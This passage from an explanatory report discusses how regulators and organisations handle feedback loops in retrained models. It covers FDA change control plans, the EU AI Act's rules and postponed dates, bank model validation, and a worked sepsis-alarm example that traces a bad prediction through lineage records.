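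A manufacturer can avoid this by choosing a better reference standard. It could have experts judge from the recorded signals whether each patient was becoming unstable when the alarm sounded or, if ethical, use outcomes from patients for whom the alarm was randomly withheld. But it must choose the standard before the FDA authorises the plan. In another of the agency's examples, a manufacturer of ventilator software had to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, and it needed a new application even though the plan covered the change itself. A company that discovers after two years that treatment has distorted its labels would probably need a new application too.

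All the examples in the FDA's guidance are hypothetical. It gives no figures for how many devices have plans, how many updates fail their tests or how often manufacturers withdraw one. The guidance sets out a careful design for controlling updates but provides no evidence of how well it works.

### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must as far as possible prevent "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many that form part of medical devices.

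It is unclear whether a system continues to learn if its provider retrains it every month and releases a new version. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the rule as covering only online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as data arrive, and not offline learning, in which a developer trains a model once on a fixed dataset. *It's complicated* (2025), an article on fairness and discrimination under the Act, also stresses that the rule applies only to systems that go on learning after release. Monthly retraining fits neither category well, because each version learns from a fixed dataset, but one that contains the consequences of using the previous version.

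The purpose of the rule supports a broader interpretation, although there is a reasonable case for the narrow one. A provider that trains a new version in its own offices, tests it and then releases it has arguably replaced the system, and the Act has separate rules for modifications. But the simulated lender in the acceptance loop retrained in separate rounds and still misjudged the risk of its loans because of its records. If only continuous updates counted, a provider could also avoid the rule by saving up a month of data and installing the result all at once.

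Other parts of the Act may cover periodic retraining. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to address feedback loops in offline systems under Article 15(1), which requires appropriate and consistent accuracy throughout a system's life. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student thesis by Deman (2026), discusses Article 10(2)(f), which requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for bias, particularly where a system's outputs influence future inputs. Because this rule applies to datasets, it should apply whenever a provider assembles a new one for retraining.

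Article 10 is probably the better protection against feedback loops, because an accuracy requirement works only if the loop reduces measured accuracy. The lender's tests showed a bad-loan rate of 1.4% when the true rate was about 21%. The Act doesn't define "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure consistency by how much a metric varies over time. By that measure, a lender that recorded 1.4% every month would appear consistent. Examining the data means asking where the outcomes came from, which would reveal that refused applicants are missing.

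Deman argues that Article 10 is mainly designed to prevent bias before release and offers little against bias that emerges later, and that "as far as possible" in Article 15(4) is too vague for providers to know what to do. For example, a lender could always approve more applicants at random, and the phrase does not specify how many would be enough. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act accepts some remaining risk and expects providers to balance its requirements, so it probably does not require unlimited random lending. But a lender that only has outcomes from its own approvals would struggle to argue that it had done everything possible.

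### Planned changes, logs and monitoring

The AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment. The provider describes planned changes in the system's technical documentation.

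An outside organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. A hospital could therefore take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it buys a model and retrains it on its own patients' data in a way the manufacturer had not planned for.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the documentation rules into questions for providers. It counts incremental model updates and threshold adjustments as self-learning. Providers should explain whether learning is switched on by default, whether they limit its speed, and how the system responds to signs of drift. They should also say whether they have tested that the original assessment remains valid after self-learning. These are good questions about control, but a provider could answer them all without explaining who or what produced the labels.

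A retraining plan also has to include claims about models that don't exist yet. Training the same kind of model twice can give different results, so testing one version doesn't guarantee how the next will perform. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* therefore treats the accuracy that a provider declares for a retrained system as a property of the whole training procedure. It proposes that providers also state an upper limit on how often that procedure produces a model below a declared standard.

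Suppose a provider trains 59 models independently with the same recipe and all of them meet the standard. A recipe that failed 5% of the time would have only a 4.8% chance of producing 59 passing models (0.95⁵⁹), so the provider can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. But this confidence applies only to data like the data the provider used. If using the model changes next month's outcomes, the same recipe may fail more often, or meet a standard that the feedback loop has made meaningless.

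As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 72, providers must monitor how their systems perform after release. The Act doesn't list propensities among the things to log, so a provider might comply and still be unable to correct for selective labels.

Monitoring rules can cause harm if a provider responds to every fall in accuracy in the same way. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of requirements for auditing AI, calls for a documented retraining process and regular checks for drift. It also says that if a system no longer meets its reliability targets, its operator should inform the people concerned and, if necessary, update the system or shut it down in a controlled way. This is sensible for a broken image classifier, but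 a sepsis alarm that prevents shock would also miss its targets, because the shock it predicted would not occur. The operator would therefore have to find out why accuracy fell before deciding whether to update the system or shut it down.

### When the European rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in time to postpone them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

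| System | Example | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | A model that scores loan applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | A sepsis alarm that is part of a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 10 and 15, which contain rules on feedback loops, are among those postponed. The monitoring duty in Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter and the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But Article 72 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also delayed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation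 Timeline* (2026).

The delay also leaves time to clarify the rules on retraining. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines could clarify how specific a retraining plan must be. A plan to "retrain when performance falls" would give a provider far more freedom than one that specifies the data, the trigger and the test.

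Chatbots, coding assistants and film recommenders are generally not high-risk under the Act, so its rule on feedback loops won't apply to many of the systems that learn most directly from user reactions.

### Independent validation in banks

Banks had formal procedures for checking models long before the AI Act. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get a model changed. Validation covered a model's design, its continuing performance and how its forecasts compared with actual results. Material changes also needed validation.

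This requires the reviewer to understand the model and look for its limits, not just sign a test report. The guidance also encouraged banks to compare a model with other models and outside data, which could expose errors that don't show up in the bank's own records. Comparing forecasts with results is the weak point for credit models, because a bank has results only for the loans it made. A validator could do this check perfectly and still approve the model with the 1.4% bad-loan rate. To challenge that model effectively, the validator would have to ask about the refused applicants.

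### Corrections stored outside the model

A system can also use feedback without retraining. Its developers store corrections in a separate database and leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. When a user corrects an answer, a reviewer approves or rejects the correction. For each new case, the system searches the database for similar approved corrections. It can apply a matching correction directly or, if it uses a language model, add the correction to the model's instructions.

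In the earlier email example, a user moves a message about pensions from "advertising" to "finance", and a reviewer who can't see either label also chooses "finance". When a similar message arrives, the system finds the correction and files the message under "finance". If the reviewer made a mistake, deleting the stored correction removes its effect. Removing the influence of a single example from a retrained model is much harder, because training spreads it across many weights.

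The reviewer sees only the errors that users noticed. Errors that users miss don't become training labels, so they can't spread to a new model, but the organisation still needs blind relabelling to find them. Corrections also go out of date, and a model with fixed weights won't adapt to a new kind of fraud unless somebody has corrected a similar case.

The AI Act's rule on feedback loops may apply to a system even if its weights don't change. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act regulates whole systems, which can include databases as well as models. A high-risk system whose answers change as its database grows is arguably continuing to learn.

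### The designs compared

The table gives the answers to the two questions that distinguish supervised drift correction from blind self-reinforcement. It also includes Cursor's coding model and the changes OpenAI promised after withdrawing its GPT-4o update.

| Design | Are the labels independent of the model? | What can stop an update? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Not necessarily. Test data are separate from training data, but treatment may have changed the outcomes in both | Criteria that the FDA approved in advance |
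| EU AI Act, once the rules apply | Providers must examine data for feedback loops, but can choose the method | A new assessment, if the change is substantial and unplanned |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Only partly, since results come mainly from approved loans | Independent validators |
| Cursor's Composer | No, rewards come from reactions to the current model | Tests before each release, as often as every five hours |
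| OpenAI's promised process | Partly, with expert testing alongside user ratings | Concerns about behaviour, even if A/B results are good |
| Database of reviewed corrections | Partly, since reviewers are independent but users choose what they see | A reviewer, for each correction |

Every design has some way to stop an update, but none guarantees a supply of outcomes that the model did not influence. Regulators may find it easier to require a test than to require randomly approved loans or withheld alarms, which can cost lenders money and harm patients. The AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem because it requires providers to look for feedback loops. The FDA could do something similar by adding a question to its appendix about how the device's earlier outputs affected the outcomes in the training and test data.

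### Tracing a missed alarm

A lineage record links a model version to the data, labels, tests and approvals behind it. If the record is also linked to a log of individual predictions, an investigator can start from one bad prediction and work backwards.

Suppose a patient on a general ward goes into septic shock without any alarm. The hospital uses version 8 of its sepsis model, retrained on the outcomes of patients whom version 7 had scored. The investigator finds these entries:

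| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 8, which gave the patient a score of 24% |
| Action taken | No alarm and no extra treatment |
| Propensity | The chance of an alarm was 0 for this patient, and 1 for similar patients in the training data |
| Data version | March records, in which version 7 gave similar patients a score of 40% |
| Outcome source | Blood-pressure readings over the next six hours, from treated and untreated patients |
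| Labeller | A program that applied a fixed definition of shock |
| Test result | Brier score of 0.182, against 0.208 for version 7, on outcomes from the same source |
| Approver | A manager who saw only the test report |

There was no alarm because the score was 24%, below the 30% threshold. The data version shows where the score came from. In March, 24 of every 100 similar patients went into shock, and version 8 learned that rate.

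The investigator must then find out whether the risk had really fallen. The propensities show that version 7 sounded an alarm for every similar patient, so the hospital has no randomly chosen patients without an alarm for comparison. But the log also records whom doctors treated after each alarm. Among the untreated patients, 40% went into shock, which matches version 7's score. Unless doctors chose whom to treat because of signs they didn't record, version 7 was right and treatment had lowered the recorded rate of shock.

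The remaining entries show why nobody caught the mistake. The labelling program applied its definition correctly, so checking individual labels would have found no errors. The wrong model did better on a test that used outcomes from the same source as the training data, and the approver had no other evidence.

The hospital can now restore version 7 and mark the March outcomes as affected by alarms. It can also use the record to find other models trained on the same data, such as one that predicts deaths. The same record can identify patients who may still be on the ward and whom version 7 would have flagged but version 8 scored below the threshold.

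Without the record of treatment, the fall from 40% to 24% would have looked like a real drop in risk. Without the model version recorded for each prediction, the investigator couldn't have told which model had influenced which outcomes. If the hospital had kept only the final test report, the approval would have looked sound.

A lineage record can't include information that nobody collected, such as a doctor's unwritten reasons for treating one patient and not another. To keep the record trustworthy, it should be stored so that developers can't edit test results or approvals afterwards. An outside auditor also needs access to the entries themselves, since a summary can omit important ones.

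Organisations also have to keep records long enough. The AI Act's minimum of six months may be enough for a sepsis alarm, where the outcome is known within hours, but a borrower may default years after the lender approved the loan. If the lender has deleted the propensity by then, it can no longer weight that outcome correctly. The quality rules that the FDA cites are stricter, requiring manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device and at least two years after its release. For a model that learns from outcomes, a sensible minimum is to keep each prediction's record until the outcome is known and the organisation has retired every model trained on that record.
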